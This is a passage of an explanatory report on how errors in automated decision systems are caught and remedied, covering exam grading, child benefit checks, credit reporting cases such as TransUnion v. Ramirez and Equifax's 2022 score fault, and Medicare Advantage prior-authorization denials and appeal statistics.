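| Geographic cluster | No, the whole country was affected | Yes, in Northern Ireland |
| Confident complainants | Yes | Yes, among those who contacted MPs and reporters |
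| Reversible decision | Mostly, although some university places had gone | Mostly, through backdated payments |

The exam errors were caught quickly in large part because students received their results on the same morning, often in the same building, and could compare them with their friends'. If Ofqual had issued the 280,000 lowered grades evenly over three years, about 250 would have appeared each day across England. Many schools would have seen one disappointed student at a time and might have assumed that the student had been unlucky.

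Comparing results is only useful if people know what they should have received. Students knew their predicted grades from their university applications, and after results day they could ask their teachers which grades they had submitted. These grades were an imperfect benchmark because teachers had been too generous, but each student had one. Parents had a better benchmark because they knew they had never emigrated. Someone who received a Robodebt letter, by contrast, might have had to reconstruct several years of fortnightly earnings from old payslips to be sure that it was wrong.

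That certainty made people confident. Toal told HMRC that he had lived at the same address for 23 years and worked in the same job since 2016, and the woman who had flown to Italy pointed out that her tax records would show she worked in Belfast. Dáire Hughes, an MP whose constituency lies on the border, took up the cases of 14 families. The complaints that reached MPs and newspapers probably came from the people most willing to fight, so we learn less from them about parents who were overwhelmed by the questionnaire.

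The Northern Irish cluster accounted for only about 5 per cent of the eligible families who lost payments, but these families shared an obvious and innocent explanation, so a reporter needed only a few cases to understand what had gone wrong. In contrast, the clustering at one Dutch childminding agency had made its clients look like participants in a fraud. Families in Britain had more varied explanations, such as a cancelled holiday, a ferry home or a flight missing from the records, and their cases became news only after the Belfast ones.

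Finally, both decisions were easy to reverse. The exam boards already had the teachers' grades on file, and HMRC could restart payments. This may explain why the errors were corrected quickly better than it explains why they were found quickly. Robodebt was on the front pages within months of its online launch, but ending it meant giving up billions of dollars in expected savings. HMRC also expected large savings, about £350 million over five years, but it could correct the worst faults and keep most of its scheme.

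Two cases aren't enough to show which of these conditions matters most, because several were present in both. The cases were also chosen because people caught the errors quickly, so they provide no evidence about errors with the same features that nobody caught. The child benefit case does suggest that people can catch an error quickly even when its results don't all arrive on one day, and the exam case suggests that they can do so without a geographic cluster. Scotland's reversal a week earlier may have hastened England's as much as anything in the table.

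Both errors harmed people despite being exposed quickly. Students lost places in the four days before the reversal, and thousands of parents went without money while they looked for bank statements. HMRC reduced that harm mainly by giving families, since March 2026, at least a month to respond before it suspends payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases, and slightly more than half of those families were eligible.

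## Credit reports: when an error is too small for the courts

An applicant who is denied a car loan usually has nothing to compare the decision with, unlike the students in England, who knew their predicted grades, and the parents in Belfast, who knew where they lived. In the United States, three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's debts and sell them as credit reports to banks, landlords and car dealers. They also sell credit scores, which are calculated from those records to predict whether someone will repay. An error may prevent one borrower from buying a house and have no effect on another, and neither may ever learn of it.

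The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires these agencies to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. If an agency wilfully breaks the Act, each person affected can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, which makes it worth suing over small harms. In 2021 the US Supreme Court sharply limited who can use that right in federal court.

### A terrorist alert based on a name

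In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and TransUnion's report included an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent him a copy without the alert. It notified him of the match in a separate letter, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico.

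TransUnion had sold these alerts as an optional extra since 2002. Its software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. The company had known of the problem since at least 2005, when Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, sued because a car dealer had received a report matching her with a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury wrote a note by hand urging TransUnion to overhaul its practices and awarded Cortez $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000. The company stopped flagging merely similar names and began to call its matches "potential", but six years after Cortez sued, it still matched people by name alone, without comparing birth dates. As with Terry Carney's first ruling against Robodebt, losing one case did not make the organisation change how it treated everyone else.

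Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters between January and July 2011. Both sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors in those months. The jury awarded each class member about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

### Why 6,332 people had no case

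Federal courts can hear a claim only from someone with standing, meaning someone who can show an injury of the right kind. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate files and the other 6,332 did not. Only Ramirez himself had standing on two further claims, about the format of the letters.

In the majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress can create a legal right but cannot turn every breach of it into an injury. The harm must be concrete and resemble one for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue. Sending a creditor a report that labels someone a possible terrorist resembles defamation. But defamation requires publication, and Kavanaugh compared an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

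The 6,332 people also argued that the alerts had put them at risk, since TransUnion could have sold their reports at any time. Kavanaugh accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent harm (an injunction), but held that damages require harm that has already happened. A driver who narrowly escapes a reckless motorist can't sue for a crash that didn't occur. He added that the plaintiffs had not shown that these people knew about the alerts, so many might first learn of their injury when they received compensation for it.

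Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote the main dissent. He argued that since the country's founding, courts had let people sue over the violation of a private right without proving further loss, citing the first copyright law, of 1790. In his view, a company owes the duty to keep an accurate file to the person in the file, so breaking it injures that person. Justice Elena Kagan, who also dissented, would require a concrete harm but would usually defer to Congress about what counts as one. She questioned why the risk of a sale was considered speculative when the company's business was selling credit reports.

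Her question can be answered roughly. The agreed figure of 1,853 covered only seven of the 46 months for which the class sought damages. TransUnion sent out reports on 22.6 per cent of the class in those seven months. If it had continued at the same rate, with each period independent of the others, it would have sent out reports on about four in five class members over the 46 months, including some 4,800 of the 6,332 whose reports it had not sent out in the seven. The true number was probably lower, because people tend to request their files when they are about to borrow, and these people had requested theirs during the seven months. Even so, thousands of the 6,332 may well have suffered the injury that the Court required.

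Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but found the inference too weak to establish any particular number. He noted that the lawyers could have asked the people concerned. *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*, a critique by the Impact Fund, which supports public-interest lawsuits, objects that the ruling relied heavily on the pre-trial agreement about the seven months.

### Equifax's frozen date

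On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some of the inputs, such as the age of a person's oldest account or the number of times they have applied for credit in the past month, depend on the current date. The new code measured them from a fixed date instead.

Suppose the date was stuck at 1 March, and a woman who had applied for three credit cards in mid-February wanted a car loan on 30 March. She had made no applications for over a month, but the server would have counted back from 1 March, found all three, and lowered her score because she seemed to need credit urgently. A man who had applied for three cards in mid-March would have gained from the same fault, because the server would have missed his applications.

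The published counts of people affected differ greatly because they measure different things. In 2022, Equifax published a count of large shifts in credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, published figures from Equifax's own analysis in a *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement in which Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. The largest count comes from a class action described in Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

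| People affected | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 million | Any change to a score or input that Equifax sent to a third party | Orrick |
| Over 600,000 | Score at least 10 points too low | CFPB |
| Under 300,000 | Score shifted by 25 points or more | Equifax |
| 139,000 | Score at least 25 points too low | CFPB |

If Equifax's figure includes shifts in both directions, as its wording suggests, as many as 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high.

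Nobody has published a total for the money borrowers lost. The CFPB found only that thousands may have received worse terms, and Equifax's early analysis suggested that few people would have received a different decision. The loss could still be serious for an individual. The first plaintiff, Nydia Jenkins of Florida, alleged that a wrong score had forced her into a car loan that cost about $150 more a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch* (2022). Over a five-year loan, that would come to $9,000.

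Equifax itself had the first evidence of the fault and made the decision to stop it. It began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change, and had fully fixed the fault by 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). The detection lag was therefore 17 days, far shorter than Robodebt's and not much longer than that of the English exam grades.

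Equifax didn't tell the people whose credit scores it had got wrong. Lenders first heard about the errors around 20 May. The news became public a week later, when an anonymous source in the credit industry contacted a trade magazine, which published *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). According to the source, Equifax had no plans at that point to notify consumers. In August a group of senators asked why it still hadn't done so (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). Equifax publicly advised anyone who suspected a problem to contact their lender.

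### Why a rejected applicant rarely finds out

American lenders that reject someone because of a credit report must tell them so, disclose the score they used and name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistake. This process works reasonably well for errors such as a stranger's debt appearing on the report.

Checking a credit report could not have revealed Equifax's 2022 error, because the reports were correct. *What Equifax's credit score errors mean for consumers* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022) pointed out that the wrong scores did not appear on them. A rejected applicant could have checked every line, found nothing wrong and concluded that the lender was strict. A new score in May would also have been correct, and a 15-point rise since March would not have looked odd, because scores change all the time. People who got their loan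 at a slightly higher interest rate had even less reason to check.

Lenders were better placed to find the victims because they could obtain the corrected scores and compare them with those they had used. In June 2022 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, reminded them of their duty to report corrected scores and said that about 12 per cent of Equifax reports might be affected. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that lowered a customer's price, and by March 2024 dozens had used the offer, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. But a borrower whose lender did not reopen the file got nothing and probably never knew that a lower price was possible.

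Even people who notice an error in their report may struggle to correct it. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. According to the CFPB, it usually asked the company that supplied the disputed information whether it was correct, and accepted the answer without review. Staff did not look at most of the documents people uploaded. Equifax also had no way to consider, when handling a dispute, whether the supplier had a wider problem. If 500 people disputed debts reported by one collection firm, the pattern would have been strong evidence against the firm, but Equifax would have handled each dispute separately, usually by asking the firm.

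### What regulators and courts did

Pennsylvania found that about 51,000 of its residents had received lower scores, and Equifax paid the state $485,000. The true number was higher, because the count excluded "soft" inquiries, credit checks that leave no trace on a person's report. New York counted more than 76,000, according to Newsday, and settled for $725,000. Both sums come to about $9.50 per resident counted. New York's settlement included restitution for some of the victims. It also requires new safeguards, including at least weekly checks of the errors customers report, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*.

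The CFPB's January 2025 order against Equifax imposed a $15 million penalty, but most of the order concerned how the company handled disputes. As for the credit scores, the Bureau found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system.

The private lawsuits, which the court combined, recovered far more. Equifax argued that the Act's accuracy rule did not clearly apply to scores. In 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May let the claim under the Act go ahead but dismissed the claims for negligence and an injunction, according to Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (2023). In August 2026 she gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement, which the plaintiffs describe as the largest ever under the Act. Equifax denies liability. The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit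 Score Misreporting Class Action*.

The *Ramirez* ruling did not block this case, because Equifax had sold the altered scores to third parties. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2026) limits the class to people whose altered score or input reached a third party. It does not require that the change hurt them, so people whose scores were too high can also claim.

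If all 4 million people claimed, each would get less than $25 after costs. The plaintiffs estimate payments of $95 to $280, assuming most people won't claim. Anyone who neither claims nor opts out gets nothing and still loses the right to sue. Every claimant gets the same amount, so a borrower in Jenkins's position could give up a $9,000 claim for $280 at most.

### Two European answers

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question in 2023. Starting in 2017, Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. One man, who had not consented, was offended by the party it linked him to and claimed €1,000 for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, JD Supra reports.

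The court held that a breach of EU data protection law entitles a person to compensation only if it caused them actual damage. The damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, according to the court's press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023). The judgment in *Österreichische Post* (2023) records that the postal company had not passed the man's data to anyone else. In an American federal court that would probably have ended his claim for damages, but in Europe he could still try to prove that he was upset. In December 2023, in a case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the court added that fear of future misuse can count as damage.

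The UK Supreme Court considered a group claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without their consent in 2011 and 2012. He relied on an old rule that lets one person represent others with the same interest, and asked the court to award every user the same sum without examining individual cases. He suggested £750 each, which would have left Google owing about £3 billion.

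The court unanimously rejected Lloyd's claim against Google. Lord Leggatt held that the data protection law then in force compensated people for financial loss or distress, and that a court would need evidence of how Google had used each person's data and what harm this had caused. Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law and left people to prove their own losses afterwards, but proving each loss would have cost more than it was worth. Equifax's victims had an advantage because the company had calculated what each person's score should have been, but the corrected score would not have proved that a lender charged them more.

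British judges were also sceptical of small individual claims for some time, as the legal blog Panopticon describes in *GDPR compensation claims*. But in August 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Farley v Paymaster*, a case in which a pension administrator had posted police officers' pension statements to old addresses, that claims did not have to meet a threshold of seriousness. It held that officers could claim for a well-founded fear of misuse, even if they could not prove that anyone had opened the letters.

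### Should people who lost nothing be able to sue?

The best argument for strict limits is that damages without proof of loss can be far out of proportion to the harm. If a jury had found that Equifax broke the Act wilfully, 4 million people would have been entitled to $100 to $1,000 each, or $400 million to $4 billion in total, although some of them had benefited from the error. Companies facing such sums may settle weak cases, and they pass at least some of the cost on to customers. Kavanaugh also argued that, under the Constitution, it is the government's job to decide which breaches of the law to pursue because it answers to voters, unlike private lawyers.

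The argument against requiring individual proof is that a real loss can end up with no claimant. Suppose an error causes lenders to refuse 12,000 of 600,000 applicants whom they would otherwise have accepted. If lenders don't keep or share the reasons for each decision, no applicant can show that she was one of the 12,000, and a court that insists on individual proof will treat the total loss as zero. Public Citizen's *Supreme Court Limits FCRA Standing in TransUnion v. Ramirez* criticises the majority for treating the violation of people's own rights as a mere failure to comply with regulations. Congress provided for fixed damages to deal with losses that are real but hard to prove.

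Both arguments have force, but they matter most at different times. Before wrong files reach a lender, paying thousands of dollars to each person affected seems excessive, and an order to correct the files would be more useful. Kavanaugh left room for injunctions in principle, but Judge May dismissed the request for one in the Equifax case, so on her reading private plaintiffs cannot get an injunction under the Act either. After the files have reached a lender, the problem is proof, because the company and the lender hold nearly all the evidence.

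Later rulings have gone both ways. A federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to break up a class of people who said a credit agency had lowered their scores by failing to reinvestigate disputed inquiries, although the agency argued they had no concrete injury, according to WBK's *Judge Denies Credit Reporting Agency's Motions for Class Decertification and Summary Judgment*. State courts can set their own standing rules, so they offered another route for people shut out by *Ramirez*. The Illinois Supreme Court narrowed that route in November 2025 in *Fausett v. Walgreen*, reading the Act as not giving uninjured consumers an automatic right to sue, Duane Morris reports.

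### Relying on regulators

If private claims are limited because enforcement belongs to the government, consumers depend largely on the government to enforce the law. Fortune (2025) noted that the CFPB's order against Equifax was part of a burst of activity just before the administration changed in January 2025. Under its new leadership, the Bureau dropped many of its pending lawsuits that year and tried to dismiss most of its staff. In the Equifax case, the largest payment by far will come from the private lawsuit, if the court approves it.

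Federal policy on lending discrimination moved in the same direction. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a practice that unjustifiably disadvantages a racial or other protected group, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against lending discrimination.

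The doctrine matters for automated lending because it lets plaintiffs base a claim on statistics, which may be the only evidence that a scoring model is biased. Without it, a plaintiff who had compared the results of thousands of applicants would still have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate.

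## Medicare Advantage: what few appeals can and cannot reveal

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a nursing facility finds out right away and can appeal, unlike a borrower with a wrong credit score. Most people who appeal a Medicare Advantage denial win. But nearly nine out of ten denials are never appealed, and nobody knows how many of those are wrong.

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, run by private insurers that receive a fixed sum per person and must cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare. An insurer keeps what it doesn't spend, so it gains from denying care, although it also has good reason to look for waste. Insurers limit spending mainly through prior authorization, in which the insurer must approve a service before the patient receives it. Traditional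 Medicare requires this for only a few services.

### Forecasts and screening

Much of the dispute concerns post-acute care, which people receive after a hospital stay, often in another facility. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

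The company naviHealth manages such care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest one, UnitedHealthcare, bought it in 2020. The naviHealth program nH Predict uses the experience of similar patients to forecast how much care a patient will need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The program forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day, according to the patient's lawyer.

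If such a forecast is an average, it has the same weakness as Robodebt's averaged incomes. Suppose half of similar patients recover in 10 days and the other half in 24. If an insurer stops paying at the average of 17 days, the slower half will lose coverage a week before they recover.

A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs naviHealth, told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool only helps to inform families and providers about what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But the health news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a forecast of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours.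 Staff had almost no room to depart from the forecast if the goal applied to each patient, but more if it applied to the average of all their patients.

Other software screens requests before anyone reads them. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff. It weighed how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud, and the labour an automatic approval would save. In the tests, staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials came from evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be right, but the denial rate could also have risen because staff trusted the software too much.

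### The nH Predict lawsuit

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, alleging that the company had used nH Predict to wrongly deny care and override the judgment of patients' own doctors. Payerchin reported that month, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the case could cover thousands of people in 21 states. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) repeats the plaintiffs' argument that members paid premiums for a proper review of their claims and that the company substituted an algorithm for it.

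In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. UnitedHealth then tried and failed to limit the evidence it had to produce. In March 2026 the judge ordered it to hand over records on whether it had designed the software to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

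No court has decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose the experts who would support a class action, and in August the parties were still disputing whether the company could add a new defence. The plaintiffs are old or were seriously ill, and some have died before the case was decided. *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), filed in July, asked the court to let the executors of William Hull's estate take his place.

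That September, social media posts presented the lawsuit as breaking news about an AI with a 90 per cent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, pointed out that the case was nearly three years old. The percentage is also misleading, because Medicare Advantage figures of that size are usually the share of appealed denials that insurers reverse, not the error rate for all denials.

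### A sharp rise hidden in a flat total

The Senate staff obtained figures that insurers had never published. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9 per cent in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the denial rate rose ninefold, from 1.4 per cent in 2019 to 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for the company.

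Over the same three years, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. Regulators saw only this overall rate. If post-acute care made up 2 per cent of requests, a rise of 14 percentage points in its denial rate would have added 0.28 points to the overall rate.

The other two insurers in the investigation show that denials can rise for reasons unrelated to a forecasting program. Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals grew by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after it held training sessions for its human reviewers, and the investigators could not tell how much it used predictive software. CVS kept its denial rate for post-acute care fairly stable but required approval for 57.5 per cent more of these services, while its membership grew by about 40 per cent. In 2022 CVS dropped a plan to require fewer approvals because the change would have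 lost it too much in savings.

UnitedHealthcare told the committee that nH Predict did not decide who could enter a facility. The denial rates can't show whether that is true or how many denials were wrong. The report cites evidence that members' need for post-acute care had not fallen, which makes a ninefold rise in the denial rate suspicious, though the company might have approved too many stays in 2019.

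### What appeals can measure

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 per cent), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5 per cent) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Insurers fully or partly overturned about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7 per cent).

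To see what these figures imply, suppose patients appeal a share *a* of all denials and win a share *r* of their appeals. Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrongful and every upheld one was correct. If *u* is the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrongful, then the wrongful share of all denials is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

The wrongful share of all denials equals *ar* if every unappealed denial was correct, and *ar* + (1 − *a*) if every one was wrongful, where *a* is the share of denials appealed and *r* is the share of those overturned. With *a* at 10 per cent and *r* at 80 per cent, the wrongful share could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent. The width of that range is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of denials appealed. A higher overturn rate moves the whole range up without narrowing it.

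Two insurers could publish identical figures even if one wrongly denied far more requests than the other. Each might deny 1,000 requests, with 100 patients appealing and 80 winning. If 45 of the 900 unappealed denials at the first insurer were also wrongful, it would have 125 wrongful denials, including the 80 overturned on appeal, or 12.5 per cent. If 720 of the 900 were wrongful at the second, it would have 800, or 80 per cent.

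In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published figures on post-acute care requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. The figures appear in two reports, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The last column of the table applies the formula to these figures and to KFF's total.

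| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Possible wrongful share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Nursing facilities have by far the highest overturn rate, and naviHealth's was even higher, at 97 per cent. But insurers deny few requests for nursing facility care, so the known minimum share of all such requests that they wrongly deny is only about 2 per cent (17 per cent of 12 per cent). The minimum is higher for long-term care hospitals, at about 8 per cent, even though they have the lowest overturn rate.

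### Why a high overturn rate proves little

People probably appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor, so the denials they don't challenge are probably correct more often than the ones they do. Some overturned denials may also have been reasonable when the insurer made them, because the doctor sent missing records only with the appeal. If so, even the lower end of the range is too high.

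Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that some insurers may reverse denials to avoid this risk. That could explain part of the 95 per cent reversal rate for nursing facilities, but the same rule applies to long-term care hospitals, where insurers uphold most denials.

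A low appeal rate is just as ambiguous. Patients may accept a denial because it was right, or because they are too ill to fight it, can't keep waiting in hospital, or don't know that most appeals succeed. Initial denials delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, so a family that needs a bed sooner may accept whatever the insurer offers.

Insurers could also improve their appeal figures without making fewer mistakes in the cases patients don't appeal. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify the denials that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated aim was "making the correct decision early in the process", and the documents show only that the group discussed the idea. Suppose the second insurer in the example used such a tool to approve in advance the 80 requests that would have won on appeal. It would then issue 920 denials,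 face 20 appeals and lose none, but 720 patients who never appealed would still be wrongly denied care.

Six large insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67 per cent of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The drop from 80.7 per cent may not be real, because these figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. The disclosure rules also don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate even a wide range like the one above for 2025.

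Comparing insurers by denial rate also requires knowing how many requests each received. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8 per cent of requests and its rival Elevance denied 4.2 per cent. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so each company issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

### What a random review adds

The only unknown in the formula is *u*, and a random sample can estimate it. Suppose reviewers take 400 unappealed denials at random and judge each one afresh. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*u*(1 − *u*)/400), which reaches its maximum of 4.9 percentage points when *u* is one half. The margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 400 files would be enough whether there were 10,000 unappealed denials or 3.6 million.

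If the reviewers find 80 wrongful denials among the 400, *u* is about 20 per cent, give or take 4 points. With *a* at 10 per cent and *r* at 80 per cent, the wrongful share of all denials is then 8 + 0.9 × 20, or 26 per cent, give or take about 3.5 points. Before the review, that share could have been anything from 8 to 98 per cent.

All this assumes that the reviewers judge correctly. Suppose only 5 per cent of denials are wrongful, but the reviewers misjudge one in ten of both the wrongful and the correct denials. Of every 100 denials, they would identify 4.5 of the 5 wrongful ones and mislabel 9.5 of the 95 correct ones as wrongful, so they would report an error rate of 14 per cent. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error around that figure but would not bring it closer to 5 per cent.

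In a review of this kind, HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined 247 denials, randomly sampled from the 12,273 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Unlike the example, the sample included appealed denials, so the review estimated the overall share directly. Coding experts checked each request against Medicare's rules and passed it to a physician if it raised a medical question. If the physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree, but a physician who sided with the insurer could close the case alone. The method was therefore more likely to miss a wrongful denial than to classify a proper denial as wrongful.

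The reviewers estimated that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is about 1,600 in the week, or 85,000 a year at the same rate. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain no such limit. In another case, a woman with cancer waited five weeks for a scan.

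Within three months, insurers had reversed some denials of care that met the coverage rules, but these reversals made up only 3 per cent of the sampled denials. Appeals and self-correction had therefore caught less than a quarter of the wrongful denials. Insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed denials that year, which is about six times the error rate among all denials. Inferring from the small number of appeals that few denials were wrongful would have missed most of the harm.

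The insurers' trade group blamed unclear guidance from Medicare for many of the errors, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The complaint had some merit, because insurers could use their own clinical criteria if these were no more restrictive than Medicare's, and HHS OIG could not tell whether regulators would have allowed some of the denials. The 13 per cent therefore counts denials of care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered, some of which may not have broken any rule. Since 2024, a rule has required insurers to follow Medicare's criteria wherever these fully settle whether care is covered.

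### Warnings since 2015

Evidence of wrongful denials was available long before the lawsuit. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, cited more than half of the insurers' contracts it audited in 2015 for inappropriate denials. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) reported that insurers had overturned 75 per cent of appealed denials from 2014 to 2016. Patients and providers had appealed only 1 per cent of denials, according to RISE's *OIG report*. That figure included refusals to pay for care already given. A UnitedHealthcare email from January 2023 noted that the company was seeing many appeals and overturned denials for post-acute care under naviHealth.

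Eleven years after those audits, no one has decided to stop the practice. The total harm is unknown. If the 2019 rate of 13 per cent still held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 of the 4.1 million requests they turned down that year, but the rate may have changed. Some patients waited an extra week for care, while others paid the bill themselves or went without.

CMS examines a sample of denials in its yearly audits but doesn't calculate an error rate from them. In 2026 it began a pilot to collect data by type of service, and it expects to require these data from all plans in 2027. HHS OIG wants CMS to collect a record of every request, including which contractor handled it. Such records would have shown the rise in nursing facility denials and would also allow sequential testing, which updates the evidence with each new case. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

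### Automated screening reaches traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026 CMS began testing automated screening in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run through 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, because few patients use these services and most of the spending is on skin substitutes.

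CMS told Bloomberg Government (*Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*) that a licensed clinician must finalise every denial and that patients and providers can appeal. Michigan's fraud findings showed that human review may not be enough. The companies also receive a percentage of the savings from the care they prevent, according to National Law Review's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that Medicare once paid auditors in a similar way, which led to many denials and a large backlog of appeals.

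DLA Piper explains that a provider whose request is refused can appeal only by performing the service anyway and submitting a claim. A doctor who won't risk working unpaid can't appeal, and the patient goes without the service. Appeals were already rare in traditional Medicare's older prior authorization schemes. In 2022 providers and patients appealed 6.4 per cent of denials and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. These figures don't show how many of the other denials were wrong, so the wrongful share of all denials could have been anywhere from 2 to 95 per cent.

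Hospitals told Congress that patients were waiting longer for care under WISeR, according to BHM's *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* (2026). Some extra waiting was inevitable because these services had not needed approval before. Hospitals also have their own interest in opposing WISeR. A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban the model.

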